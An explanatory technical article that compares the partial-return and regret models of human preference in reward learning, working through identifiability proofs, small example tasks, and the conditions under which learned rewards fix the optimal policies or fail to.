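# Identifying reward from preferences: regret and partial-return models compared

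## The question, and two models of how people compare behavior

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. The rule that produces these numbers, the reward function, is the agent's only definition of the task, so a badly chosen one leads to bad behavior however well the agent learns. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A person can see at once whether the egg came out well, but there is no obvious formula for computing that from the robot's sensor readings.

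One way around the problem is to infer the reward function from comparisons. People watch two short clips of behavior and pick the better one. After many choices, an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain them, and the agent trains on that function. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods used to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT.

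Inferring a reward function from a person's choices requires an assumption about how those choices depend on it. The usual assumption is that people tend to pick the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people instead tend to pick the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less short of the best available actions. They proved that unlimited choices based on regret determine which ways of acting are optimal, and that choices based on summed reward can fail to.

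The summed-reward assumption is the older of the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from pairwise preferences to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and their version of the assumption became the standard one. The regret paper appeared as a preprint in June 2022 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still found summed reward assumed in most of the literature, while *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists summed reward and regret as the "two mainstream preference models".

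### Tasks, policies and values

Both models start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task. It consists of

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state;
- a reward function r, which assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to the step from state s by action a to state s′;
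- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ;
- a distribution of start states.

The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on. Unless stated otherwise, γ = 1, so the return is a plain sum. Many tasks end, for instance when the agent reaches a goal. The agent then enters an absorbing state, where nothing further happens and every reward is zero.

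A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy, from every state. There may be several, since two actions can be equally good. Three quantities describe optimal behavior:

- V∗(s), the expected return from state s under an optimal policy;
- Q∗(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards;
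- A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), the optimal advantage.

The optimal advantage, A∗, is never positive, because no first action can beat the best one. It is zero for an optimal action, and for any other action it is minus the expected return lost by that one mistake. A policy is optimal exactly when it gives positive probability only to actions whose optimal advantage is zero, so knowing where A∗ is zero is enough to identify the optimal policies, without knowing anything else about the size of the rewards.

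### From choices to a reward function

People compare clips called segments, each consisting of n actions and the n + 1 states the agent passes through. A segment contains no reward information. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data.

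Each remaining comparison becomes a pair of segments σ₁ and σ₂ with a label (μ₁, μ₂). The label is (1, 0) if the person chose σ₁, (0, 1) if the person chose σ₂, and (½, ½) for a tie. The algorithm then searches for the reward function r̂ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁ | r̂) ]

Here P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r̂) is the probability that a person with reward function r̂ would choose σ₁. A comparison adds 0.105 to the loss if r̂ gives probability 0.9 to the choice the person made, and 2.303 if it gives that choice probability 0.1. Minimizing the loss means finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. If people compare the same pair many times and choose σ₁ 70% of the time, the loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7.

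We can't compute this loss without a preference model, which specifies how to get P from a reward function. The reward function assigns numbers to single steps, while P is the probability that one whole segment is preferred to another. The choice of preference model matters as much as the data, because the same labels can lead to different reward functions under different models.

### The partial-return model

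The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it, written Σσ r. The standard model puts the difference between two partial returns through the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r) = logistic( Σσ₁ r − Σσ₂ r )

When the partial returns are equal, the model gives a probability of 0.5. When one is higher by 2, the probability that it is preferred is 0.88, and when it is higher by 4, the probability is 0.98. The form comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a statistical method for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

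The logistic curve allows for human inconsistency, and the scale of the rewards sets how much of it there is. Multiplying every reward by ten turns a lead of 0.4 into a lead of 4, and a mild preference into near certainty. As the scale grows without bound, the person always chooses the segment with the better score and picks either one equally often when the scores tie. These noiseless preferences contain only the order of the segments, not the size of the gaps between their scores.

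### The regret model

Partial return leaves out where a segment begins and where it ends. A clip that stops just short of a disaster can have a perfectly good sum. Regret brings the two end points in. When every action has a single certain result, the regret of a segment that runs from state s₀ to state sₙ is

regret(σ) = V∗(s₀) − [ Σσ r + V∗(sₙ) ]

The first term is the best return available at the start. The bracket is the best return still available given the segment, which is what the agent collected during it plus the most it can collect from where it ended up. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues explained this difference to participants in one experiment as an "opportunity cost", the least money a driver loses by taking one route instead of the best one.

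The preference model keeps the logistic form, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ | r) = logistic( regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) )

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) gives a small example in which the two models make different predictions. An agent moves on a grid towards a goal and receives −1 for every step, so the best policy takes a shortest path and V∗ is minus the number of steps left. In the first segment, the agent starts 5 steps from the goal and moves away twice. In the second, it moves towards the goal twice.

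Both segments contain two steps, so both have a partial return of −2, and the partial-return model gives each a probability of 0.5. The first segment starts at a value of −5 and ends 7 steps away at a value of −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. If the second segment starts d steps away, it ends d − 2 steps away, so its regret is −d − (−2 − (d − 2)) = 0 for any d. The regret model therefore gives the second segment a probability of logistic(4), or about 0.98.

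Most people would surely choose the second segment too, though this claim relies on intuition. Knox was open about that in a short talk, *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023), and invited anyone who preferred the other segment to come and talk afterwards.

In a second example from the regret paper, the partial-return model gives the wrong clip the higher probability of being preferred. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops before the crash. The other shows a car that escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within either clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return, even though its car is about to hit the wall.

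The two models agree when two segments start in the same state, involve no chance and both run to the end of the task. Their start values are then equal and their end values are zero, so the segments differ in regret by the same amount as in partial return. Summing rewards is therefore a sensible way to compare whole attempts at a task from a common starting point. It becomes a problem for short clips cut from different places, which are what Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors.

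### Regret when outcomes depend on chance

The formula with start and end values goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues mention the purchase of a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in a thousand. Buying has an expected return of −0.9 and declining has a return of 0, so declining is the best decision and V∗ is 0. If the agent buys a ticket and wins, the segment's partial return is 99, and the formula gives a regret of 0 − 99 = −99. The bad decision therefore scores far better than the right one, which has a regret of 0.

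The remedy is to charge each action with its expected result in place of its actual one. For a single action, this replaces the reward received plus the value of the state reached with Q∗(s, a), which averages over everything that could have happened. The regret of the action becomes V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), which is −A∗(s, a), and for a whole segment

regret(σ) = − [ A∗(s₀, a₀) + A∗(s₁, a₁) + … + A∗(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) ]

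Buying the ticket now has a regret of 0.9, whether it wins or loses. In general, a segment has zero regret when all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, regardless of luck. The theorem about regret depends on this property.

When transitions are deterministic, the two formulas agree, because the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In the grid example, each step away from the goal has an optimal advantage of −2, one for the step itself and one for the step back, so two such steps give a regret of 4, as before. With a discount factor below 1, γᵗ multiplies both the t-th term of the sum and the t-th reward in the partial return, counting from t = 0.

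The general form models people as judging decisions, while the form with start and end values models them as judging outcomes. A person who thinks the lottery winner did well is judging the outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reverse the sign of the outcome-based form and treat it as a third preference model for tasks with chance, which they call "change in expected return". From here on, "regret" means the general form.

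Regret is harder to compute than partial return. Scoring a segment by regret under a candidate reward function requires V∗ and Q∗ for that candidate, so an algorithm must solve the whole task, or approximate a solution, each time the candidate changes. Partial return only requires adding up the segment's rewards. Assmus and colleagues also object that someone who does not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate how far a segment departs from it. Both are serious difficulties in practice, but neither affects what we could learn from people's choices if they did choose by regret.

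### What it means to identify a reward

Definition 3.1 of the regret paper makes that last question precise. A learner knows an MDP's states, actions and transition probabilities, but not its reward function or discount factor. A labeler compares every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely many times, choosing with the probabilities that a preference model gives under the hidden reward function and discount factor. The learner then looks for a reward function and discount factor that minimize the cross-entropy loss on these labels, using the same preference model. The preference model is identifiable if, for every segment length n and every MDP, every solution the learner could reach has the same set of optimal policies as the hidden reward function and discount factor.

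Knox and colleagues put all pairs of a reward function and a discount factor that have the same optimal policies in the given task into one equivalence class. The learner succeeds if it finds any pair in the right class, even if the reward numbers differ from the original ones. In the grid task, a reward of −1 per step without discounting is in the same class as −2 per step without discounting, −1 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing before it with a discount factor of 0.9, because they all make exactly the shortest paths optimal.

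A more general way to move within a class is potential shaping, which assigns a number, the potential, to every state, with zero for the absorbing state. It adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Along any path, these additions cancel except for the potential of the first state, which no later action can affect, so the optimal policies don't change. The definition requires identifying only the class because all rewards in it have the same optimal policies.

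In another respect, the definition is strict because it covers every task and every segment length. A model is unidentifiable if the learner can end up with the wrong optimal policies in even one small MDP. Showing that a model is unidentifiable therefore doesn't establish how often this failure occurs in tasks people care about.

The definition concerns only the information in the preferences. It assumes unlimited labels and a perfect search for the minimum, which rules out too little data or a weak learning algorithm as the cause of a failure. A failure therefore means that the labels do not determine which policies are optimal. The definition does not depend on whether real people choose by regret, partial return or something else. Knox and colleagues call this part of their work a normative analysis because it concerns which model one would want people to follow, given how much their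 choices would then reveal.

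## Why regret preferences settle which policies are optimal

Theorem 3.1 of the regret paper states that the regret preference model is identifiable. Knox and colleagues prove this for any model in which the segment with less regret is preferred more than half the time and two segments with equal regret are each preferred half the time. This includes models with logistic noise of any scale and models with no noise.

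A small task makes the proof easier to follow. A corridor has two cells, Near and Far, which lie one and two steps from a goal. The agent moves forward or back, and every move gives a reward of −1. Moving back from Far runs into a wall and leaves the agent in Far. Without discounting, V∗(Near) = −1 and V∗(Far) = −2. Moving forward is optimal in both cells. Moving back wastes one step in Far, so A∗(Far, back) = −1, and two steps in Near, so A∗(Near, back) = −2. The segments of two actions have the following regrets:

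| Actions | States passed through | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| forward, forward | Far, Near, goal | 0 |
| forward, any | Near, goal, goal | 0 |
| back, forward | Far, Far, Near | 1 |
| forward, back | Far, Near, Far | 2 |
| back, back | Far, Far, Far | 2 |
| back, forward | Near, Far, Near | 2 |
| back, back | Near, Far, Far | 3 |

### The proof

Let (r, γ) be the hidden reward function and discount factor, and let (r̂, γ̂) be any pair that minimizes the loss on the labels.

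1. The learned pair reproduces every preference probability. The loss on a pair of segments is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the frequency in the labels. The hidden (r, γ) reaches this lowest point on all pairs of segments at once, because it generated the labels. Any other minimizer must do the same, or its total loss would be higher.

2. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, from the first to the last. Regret is a sum of terms −γᵗA∗, none of them negative, so the sum is zero only if each term is. (The printed definition of an optimal segment has misnumbered indices and leaves out the first action, but the proof needs all of them.)

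3. The top-ranked segments are therefore the optimal ones. The preference probabilities rank all segments, since one segment beats another more than half the time exactly when it has less regret. Some segments have zero regret, because every state has at least one optimal action. No segment can have less, so the zero-regret segments are the ones that nothing beats.

4. Every optimal action appears in a top-ranked segment. Take a state s and an action a that is optimal there. Let the segment begin with a, and choose an optimal action in each state that follows. If the task ends early, the segment stays in the absorbing state, where no action loses anything. The result has zero regret. Knox and colleagues leave this step implicit, but without it an optimal action might never show up among the winners.

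5. The optimal actions fix the optimal policies, which are the policies that use only optimal actions.

The learned pair gives the same probabilities as the hidden one, so it has the same top-ranked segments, optimal actions and optimal policies. In the corridor, the top-ranked segments are the first two in the table, which contain the moves forward from Far and from Near. The only optimal policy always moves forward.

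Steps 2 to 5 depend only on whether a probability is above, below or equal to one half. A labeler who always picks the segment with less regret therefore provides enough information. This matters because noise in human choices usually represents error, and a method that needed those errors to follow one particular distribution would be fragile.

### Where the proof fails without discounting

The last step relies on a rule that the background above gave without any condition: a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions whose optimal advantage is zero. The rule holds for every discount factor below 1. If a policy uses only such actions, then for any number of steps k,

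V∗(s) = expected discounted reward over the first k steps + γᵏ × expected V∗ of the state reached after k steps

When γ < 1, γᵏ goes to zero as k grows, and so does the last term. The policy's rewards alone then add up to V∗(s), so the policy is optimal. When γ = 1, the last term need not go to zero.

A task with one state and two actions is a counterexample to the rule. "Stay" gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is, while "exit" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Without discounting, V∗ is 1, and the agent can earn it by exiting at once or by staying once and then exiting. Both actions therefore have an optimal advantage of zero, so every segment has zero regret and the labeler is indifferent between all of them. A reward function that is zero everywhere predicts the same indifference, so it also minimizes the loss. Staying forever is optimal under that reward function,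 but it earns 0 under the true one, where the optimal return is 1.

Delaying the exit by one step, or by a thousand, does not reduce the return. The only mistake is never exiting, and no finite segment contains that mistake.

This difficulty is known from the theory of undiscounted tasks. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, describe a state with the same choice, where the agent can stay for 0 or move on for 1. They note that a policy that always picks an action with the highest Q∗ may still not be optimal, and cite Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes for the extra condition needed for optimality. In the equation above, the missing condition is that the expected V∗ of the state reached must shrink to zero, but it remains at 1 if the agent always stays.

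Discounting breaks the tie. With γ = 0.9, exiting now is still worth 1, but staying once and then exiting is worth only 0.9, so staying has a regret of 0.1. Under logistic preferences, the probability of preferring "exit" to "stay" is 0.525, which the all-zero reward can't reproduce. But telling 0.525 from 0.5 with a margin of two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons of the same two segments. With γ = 0.999, the probability is 0.50025 and the number of comparisons rises to about 16 million. A noiseless labeler would reveal the difference in a single comparison.

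The learner's candidate discount factors must also be below 1. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere and the true discount factor is 0.9, so every policy is optimal. A learner that may choose γ̂ = 1 could learn a reward of 1 for exiting. This reward also predicts indifference everywhere, but it wrongly makes staying forever suboptimal.

For tasks without discounting, a standard condition from shortest-path problems closes the gap. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) takes it from work by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. The condition is that at least one policy is sure to reach the end of the task, and every policy that isn't sure to reach it has an infinite expected cost from some state. A policy that uses only zero-advantage actions can't have an infinite expected cost, because the equation above bounds its total cost, so under the condition it must reach the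 end, where V∗ is zero. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) usually makes the simpler assumption that every step has a positive minimum cost, which rules out zero-cost loops. The corridor satisfies this, since every move costs 1. The learner must also restrict its search to reward functions that meet the condition, which excludes the all-zero reward.

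The theorem needs this small repair. Knox and colleagues work without discounting by default, and they tell readers who want the undiscounted version of the theory to set every discount factor to 1. Loops with zero reward can also arise in the kind of task they study. In the grid task they later used with human subjects, a step onto white road gives a reward of -1, while a coin on that cell adds 1 and never disappears. An agent that moved back and forth between two neighboring coins would therefore receive 0 at every step, forever.

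### What else the proof needs

Labeling every pair of segments is demanding even in a modest task. Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments in their grid task. The segments must include those that run past the end of the task. Otherwise, a state one step from the goal might never appear at the start of a three-step segment, and its best action could be missing from the data. However, the conclusion doesn't require labels for every pair. With one-step segments, comparing the actions available in each state with one another would be enough, because the actions preferred in each state are the optimal ones.

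The learner must know the transition probabilities, compute V∗ and Q∗ exactly, and search all reward functions. If it searches only a restricted family, such as weighted sums of a few features, there may be no function in that family that reproduces the labels, and then the first step of the proof fails. The learning algorithm in Knox and colleagues' experiments approximates the optimal values, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

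The strongest assumption is that the labeler judges by true regret and so recognizes which actions are optimal. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will do this less well where they have less expertise. If a labeler wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, they will judge routes across it to be mistakes, and the learner will learn a reward function that makes the detour optimal. When γ is below 1, some reward function will always fit such labels, because the learner can use the labeler's mistaken advantages as rewards.

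The labeler must already know the answer that the learner is looking for, which arguably makes the theorem nearly circular. The theorem shows that knowledge of good behavior passes from the labeler to the learner without loss, but it offers no way to find good behavior that the labeler can't recognize. Still, recognizing a good move is often easier than writing down a reward function, which is what the learner lacks. Knox and colleagues compare their assumption to a common one in imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations assumed to be optimal or nearly optimal.

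Regret preferences also show whether two actions are equally good, which demonstrations don't. If a person demonstrates one of two equally good actions, the learner can't tell whether the other is equally good or worse. The all-zero reward is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every action optimal. Comparisons by regret would show a tie between the two good actions and a preference for either over a bad one. Apart from undiscounted tasks with free loops, the all-zero reward fits such labels only if every policy is optimal under the true reward.

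### What the preferences leave undetermined

How much the learner can find out beyond the optimal policies depends on the noise. Noiseless labels reveal only the order of the regrets, but if the noise is logistic and its scale is known, each preference probability P reveals the size of a difference:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁), where P is the probability that σ₁ wins

Let σ₁ be a top-ranked segment, with zero regret, and let σ₂ be the segment that starts in Near, moves back and then moves forward. σ₁ is preferred to σ₂ with probability 0.881, so σ₂ has a regret of ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. Its only mistake is the first move, so A∗(Near, back) = −2. The learner can find the optimal advantage of any action this way, using a segment that starts with the action and continues optimally. No unknown constant remains, because the maximum of A∗ in every state is zero. If the noise scale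 is unknown, all the advantages are off by a common positive factor, which doesn't affect where they are zero.

Even when A∗ is known exactly, many reward functions remain possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) identified them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for a known discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Two reward functions have the same A∗ exactly when one can be turned into the other through potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. It also allows any reward for transitions that never happen.

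Neither change affects A∗. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers both Q∗(s, a) and V∗(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, A∗, stays the same. Redistribution doesn't change the expected reward of any action, and Q∗ depends on the reward only through that expectation.

For the converse, suppose two reward functions have the same A∗. Shaping the first with the potential Φ(s) = V∗₁(s) − V∗₂(s), the difference between their optimal values, makes its optimal values equal those of the second. Their Q∗ values are then equal too, since Q∗ = A∗ + V∗. An action's expected reward is Q∗(s, a) minus the discounted expected V∗ of the next state, so the expected rewards are also equal. The two reward functions can then differ only by redistribution, meaning how they distribute the same expected reward across next states.

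Shaping can make a reward function look very different. In the corridor, let the potential of each cell be its optimal value, −2 for Far and −1 for Near. Moving forward from Far then has a reward of −1 + (−1) − (−2) = 0, and moving back from Near has a reward of −1 + (−2) − (−1) = −2. The shaped rewards are the optimal advantages. Regret preferences are the same whether every move has a reward of −1 or moving forward has a reward of 0 and moving back has a reward of −1 or −2.

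The learner may not need the true discount factor either. Suppose an agent can take 5 now and end the task, or wait one step and then receive 10. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9, so taking the 5 has an optimal advantage of −4. If the learner kept the original rewards but used a discount factor of 0.3, waiting would be worth only 3 and the agent would wrongly take the 5. If the learner instead uses A∗ as the reward, taking the 5 gives a reward of −4 and every other action gives 0. Waiting is then optimal whatever the discount factor, because each action's reward already includes its later consequences. In their 2023 paper on optimal advantage, Knox and colleagues prove that using A∗ as the reward preserves the optimal policies in general, for any discount factor. Without discounting, their proof must also exclude free loops, since A∗ is zero everywhere in the stay-or-exit task.

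With one-step segments, A∗ combined with any discount factor below 1 reproduces all the labels, so the labels give no information about the true discount factor. In longer segments, moving back from Near adds its full regret when it is the first action and γ times as much when it is the second, so under logistic noise the ratio of the two gives γ. Knowing the optimal policies alone would not be enough to identify γ. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for any reward function and discount factor, a change to any other discount factor between 0 and 1 can be offset by a change of reward function that keeps the optimal policies exactly the same.

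### Using the learned reward in a changed task

These ambiguities don't matter as long as the agent stays in the task where the labels came from. But people often want to use a reward function elsewhere. For instance, they might learn it in a simulator and then use it for a robot in a real building, where the states and actions may be the same but the transition probabilities differ.

Potential shaping is harmless here, provided that it credits the state the agent actually reaches. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that such shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. It also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can lead to worse policies in some tasks, a result that covers redistribution.

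Suppose a ferry lands on the north bank or the south bank with equal probability. The true reward is 4 for the north and 0 for the south, so taking the ferry is worth 2 on average. Walking is worth 1, and the task ends either way. A reward of −6 for the north and 10 for the south also averages 2. Both reward functions give walking a regret of 1 and the ferry a regret of 0, so they lead to identical preferences. If the ferry instead lands in the north 90% of the time, it is worth 3.6 under the true reward and remains the better choice, but under the other reward it is worth 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × 10 = −4.4, so walking becomes better.

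The ferry could have any value in the new task, not just −4.4, because the old task requires only that the two landing rewards add up to 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when an action's transition probabilities change, the learned reward could assign that action any expected reward and still fit the original data perfectly. Regret preferences don't depend on which outcome occurred, so they contain no information about what each outcome is worth.

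Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and the action rules out redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues point out, but it doesn't make the learned reward safe to transfer. In a task without chance, the action determines the next state, so a shaping term based on the next state can become part of the reward for the action. In the corridor, for example, the optimal advantages are 0 for "forward" and −1 or −2 for "back". If someone reverses the controls so that "forward" moves the agent away from the goal, these rewards are still higher for "forward", so the agent presses it forever and never reaches the goal. With the original reward of −1 per move, it would switch to "back".

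## Four decision problems where partial-return preferences fall short

Knox and colleagues use four examples to show that the partial-return model is unidentifiable. In each, two versions of a task produce the same preferences but have different optimal actions. The first two examples prove Theorem 3.2, that the model is unidentifiable when labels are noiseless. The other two apply at any level of noise.

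### A gamble

An agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one, and then the task ends. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either r_win or −10, with equal probability. If r_win is 11, the risky action gives 0.5 on average and is the best choice. If r_win is 9, it gives −0.5 on average, so the agent should choose the safe action.

A labeler who judges segments by partial return ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing. This ranking is the same whether r_win is 11, 9 or any other positive number. Longer segments don't help, because every reward after the first step is zero. Even with noiseless labels from the task where r_win is 11, a learner may therefore infer that it is 9 and always choose the safe action.

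Preferences based on regret differ between the two tasks. When r_win is 11, the gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so the labeler prefers even a lost gamble to the safe outcome. When r_win is 9, the safe action has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.5, so the labeler prefers the safe outcome even to a won gamble. Only the general form of regret distinguishes the tasks, because the outcome-based form ranks the three outcomes just as partial return does.

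In utility theory, preferences between outcomes yield only an ordinal utility function, which gives the order of the outcomes. Preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, can yield a cardinal utility function, which also fixes how the gaps between outcomes compare. An even gamble is worth taking if the gap between winning and playing safe is larger than the gap between playing safe and losing. The ratio of the first gap to the second is 1.1 when r_win is 11 and 0.9 when r_win is 9, so the right decision changes even though the order of the outcomes does not. Partial-return preferences miss this difference because partial return depends only on how the gamble turned out, whereas regret takes into account the whole lottery.

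*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a related result for language models. No algorithm can always pick the best model from ordinal comparisons of answers, because these comparisons don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

Real choices are noisy, and if the noise is logistic, unlimited labels would reveal the missing ratio. But the difference in choice rates is very small. If r_win is 11, the labeler will choose the safe outcome over the win with probability 1/(1 + e¹¹), or about once in 60,000 comparisons. If r_win is 9, this happens about once in 8,100 comparisons. Even after 10,000 comparisons of this one pair with r_win at 9, there is a 29% chance that the labeler has never chosen the safe outcome. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain a single comparison of any given pair.

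The signal also depends on the exact form of the noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the safe outcome is preferred to the win in 5.002% of comparisons when r_win is 11 and in 5.011% when it is 9. Telling these rates apart with a margin of two standard errors would take about 20 million comparisons.

Noise is more useful when it is large relative to the rewards. If we divide all the rewards by ten, the labeler prefers the win 75% of the time in one task and 71% in the other, and about 500 comparisons are enough to tell the two tasks apart.

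Knox and colleagues also tested gambles on random 5 × 5 grids. Each grid had one safe exit with a reward of 50 and between one and seven risky exits, which gave a win or a loss with equal probability. All other steps had a reward of −1. For each grid, they generated 3,000 labeled pairs of three-step segments, and the learner always assumed logistic noise. The table shows the number of grids, out of ten, in which the learned reward led to near-optimal behavior.

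| Win / loss | Average | Regret, with or without noise | Partial return, noiseless | Partial return, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1000 / −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 / −1000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Only the second and fourth rows are informative tests of the models. In the first, even a win is worse than the safe exit, so the order of the outcomes is enough to determine the right choice. In the third, the risky exits are worth almost as much as the safe one, so a wrong choice loses little return. With noiseless labels, partial return failed every time in both informative rows. Noise is unlikely to explain its success with noisy labels in the fourth row, because a win there beats the safe exit by 50, and a labeler would choose the safe exit only about once in 5 × 10²¹ comparisons. The learning algorithm probably arrived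 by chance at reward values that favored the safe exit.

### A route longer than the segments

The second proof of Theorem 3.2 uses a task with no randomness. From the start, an agent can leave directly for a reward of −3 or take two steps through a middle state. The two-step route is better if each step has a reward of −1, for a total of −2, but worse if each step has a reward of −2, for a total of −4.

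Suppose that the labeler sees only single steps:

| Step | Reward if steps cost 1 | Reward if steps cost 2 | Regret if steps cost 1 | Regret if steps cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to end, directly | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Start to middle | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle to end | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle back to start | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

In both tasks, the three ordinary steps have the same partial return, which is higher than that of the direct exit. No single comparison of partial returns shows that the longer route requires two of these steps. Regret accounts for the second step because it includes the value of the middle state. A labeler who judges by regret therefore prefers stepping to the middle state in the first task and exiting directly in the second.

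The same thing can happen with segments of any length n. Suppose the direct exit has reward −f, and the other route takes n + 1 steps with reward −x each. The longer route is better if (n + 1)x < f, or x < f/(n + 1). But a segment contains at most n of those steps, so their total reward within it is at least −nx. If 0 < x < f/n, every segment without the direct exit beats every segment with it, and within each group the segment with fewer ordinary steps wins. The ranking is therefore the same for every x in this range. When x is between f/(n + 1) and f/n, the direct exit is optimal, yet the noiseless labels are the same as when the longer route is optimal.

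Knox and colleagues write the direct exit's reward as r_fail = −f and the reward for an ordinary step as c + r_fail/(n + 1), so c = 0 is the point where both routes cost the same. In these terms, x > f/(n + 1) means c < 0, and x < f/n means

c > r_fail/n − r_fail/(n + 1) = r_fail/(n(n + 1))

The second task therefore needs a c between r_fail/(n(n + 1)) and 0, which in the example means between −1.5 and 0. A step reward of −2 corresponds to c = −0.5. The paper instead gives the condition that c × n must be below r_fail, which here means c < −3. Each step would then have a reward below −4.5, so the labeler would prefer the direct exit to an ordinary step, and the two tasks would no longer have the same labels. The printed condition fails in this way for every n, but the theorem still holds because it needs only one working example.

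Longer segments reduce the problem, even if the route is always one step longer than the segment. With segments of n steps, a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the step penalties that fit the ranking wrongly make the direct exit the better choice. That fraction is one half for single steps and one in eleven for segments of ten. In an experiment on 30 random grids, Knox and colleagues found that longer segments clearly improved learning from noiseless partial-return labels but had no significant effect with noiseless regret labels.

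### A constant added to every reward

Logistic noise would reveal more about the two routes, but it might not settle which is better. Suppose each ordinary step has a reward of −1, and a learner infers from the noise that an ordinary step is better than the direct exit by exactly 2. Subtracting 2 from every reward preserves this gap, but the direct exit then has a reward of −5 and each ordinary step −3, so the longer route totals −6 and is no longer the best.

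The corridor from the proof about regret shows the problem more starkly. The agent starts in Far, two steps from the goal, and every move gives a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the goal returns −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, while avoiding it forever returns −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. If we add 2 to every reward, each move gives +1. Going to the goal now returns 1.9 and avoiding it forever returns 10, so the agent should avoid it.

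Partial return can't distinguish these rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) to the score of every n-step segment. The preference probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so this amount cancels at any noise level. In the corridor, where every move has the same reward, any two segments that end by the time the agent reaches the goal tie.

Regret does change with the constant. In Near, with a reward of −1 per move, moving forward has a regret of 0 and moving back has a regret of 1.71. With +1 per move, moving back has a regret of 0 and moving forward has a regret of 9, because it ends the task and gives up all later rewards.

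The constant is harmless when every attempt at a task lasts the same number of steps, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It is also harmless in tasks that never end. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a shift as the only ambiguity when there is a single objective and the trajectories being compared all have the same fixed length. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length partly because partial return performs so badly without one.

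Other methods pick a constant by normalizing the learned rewards or penalizing large ones. This makes the reward function unique but not necessarily right. In the corridor, normalizing the rewards to an average of zero would make every move worth 0, and the agent would have no reason to reach the goal.

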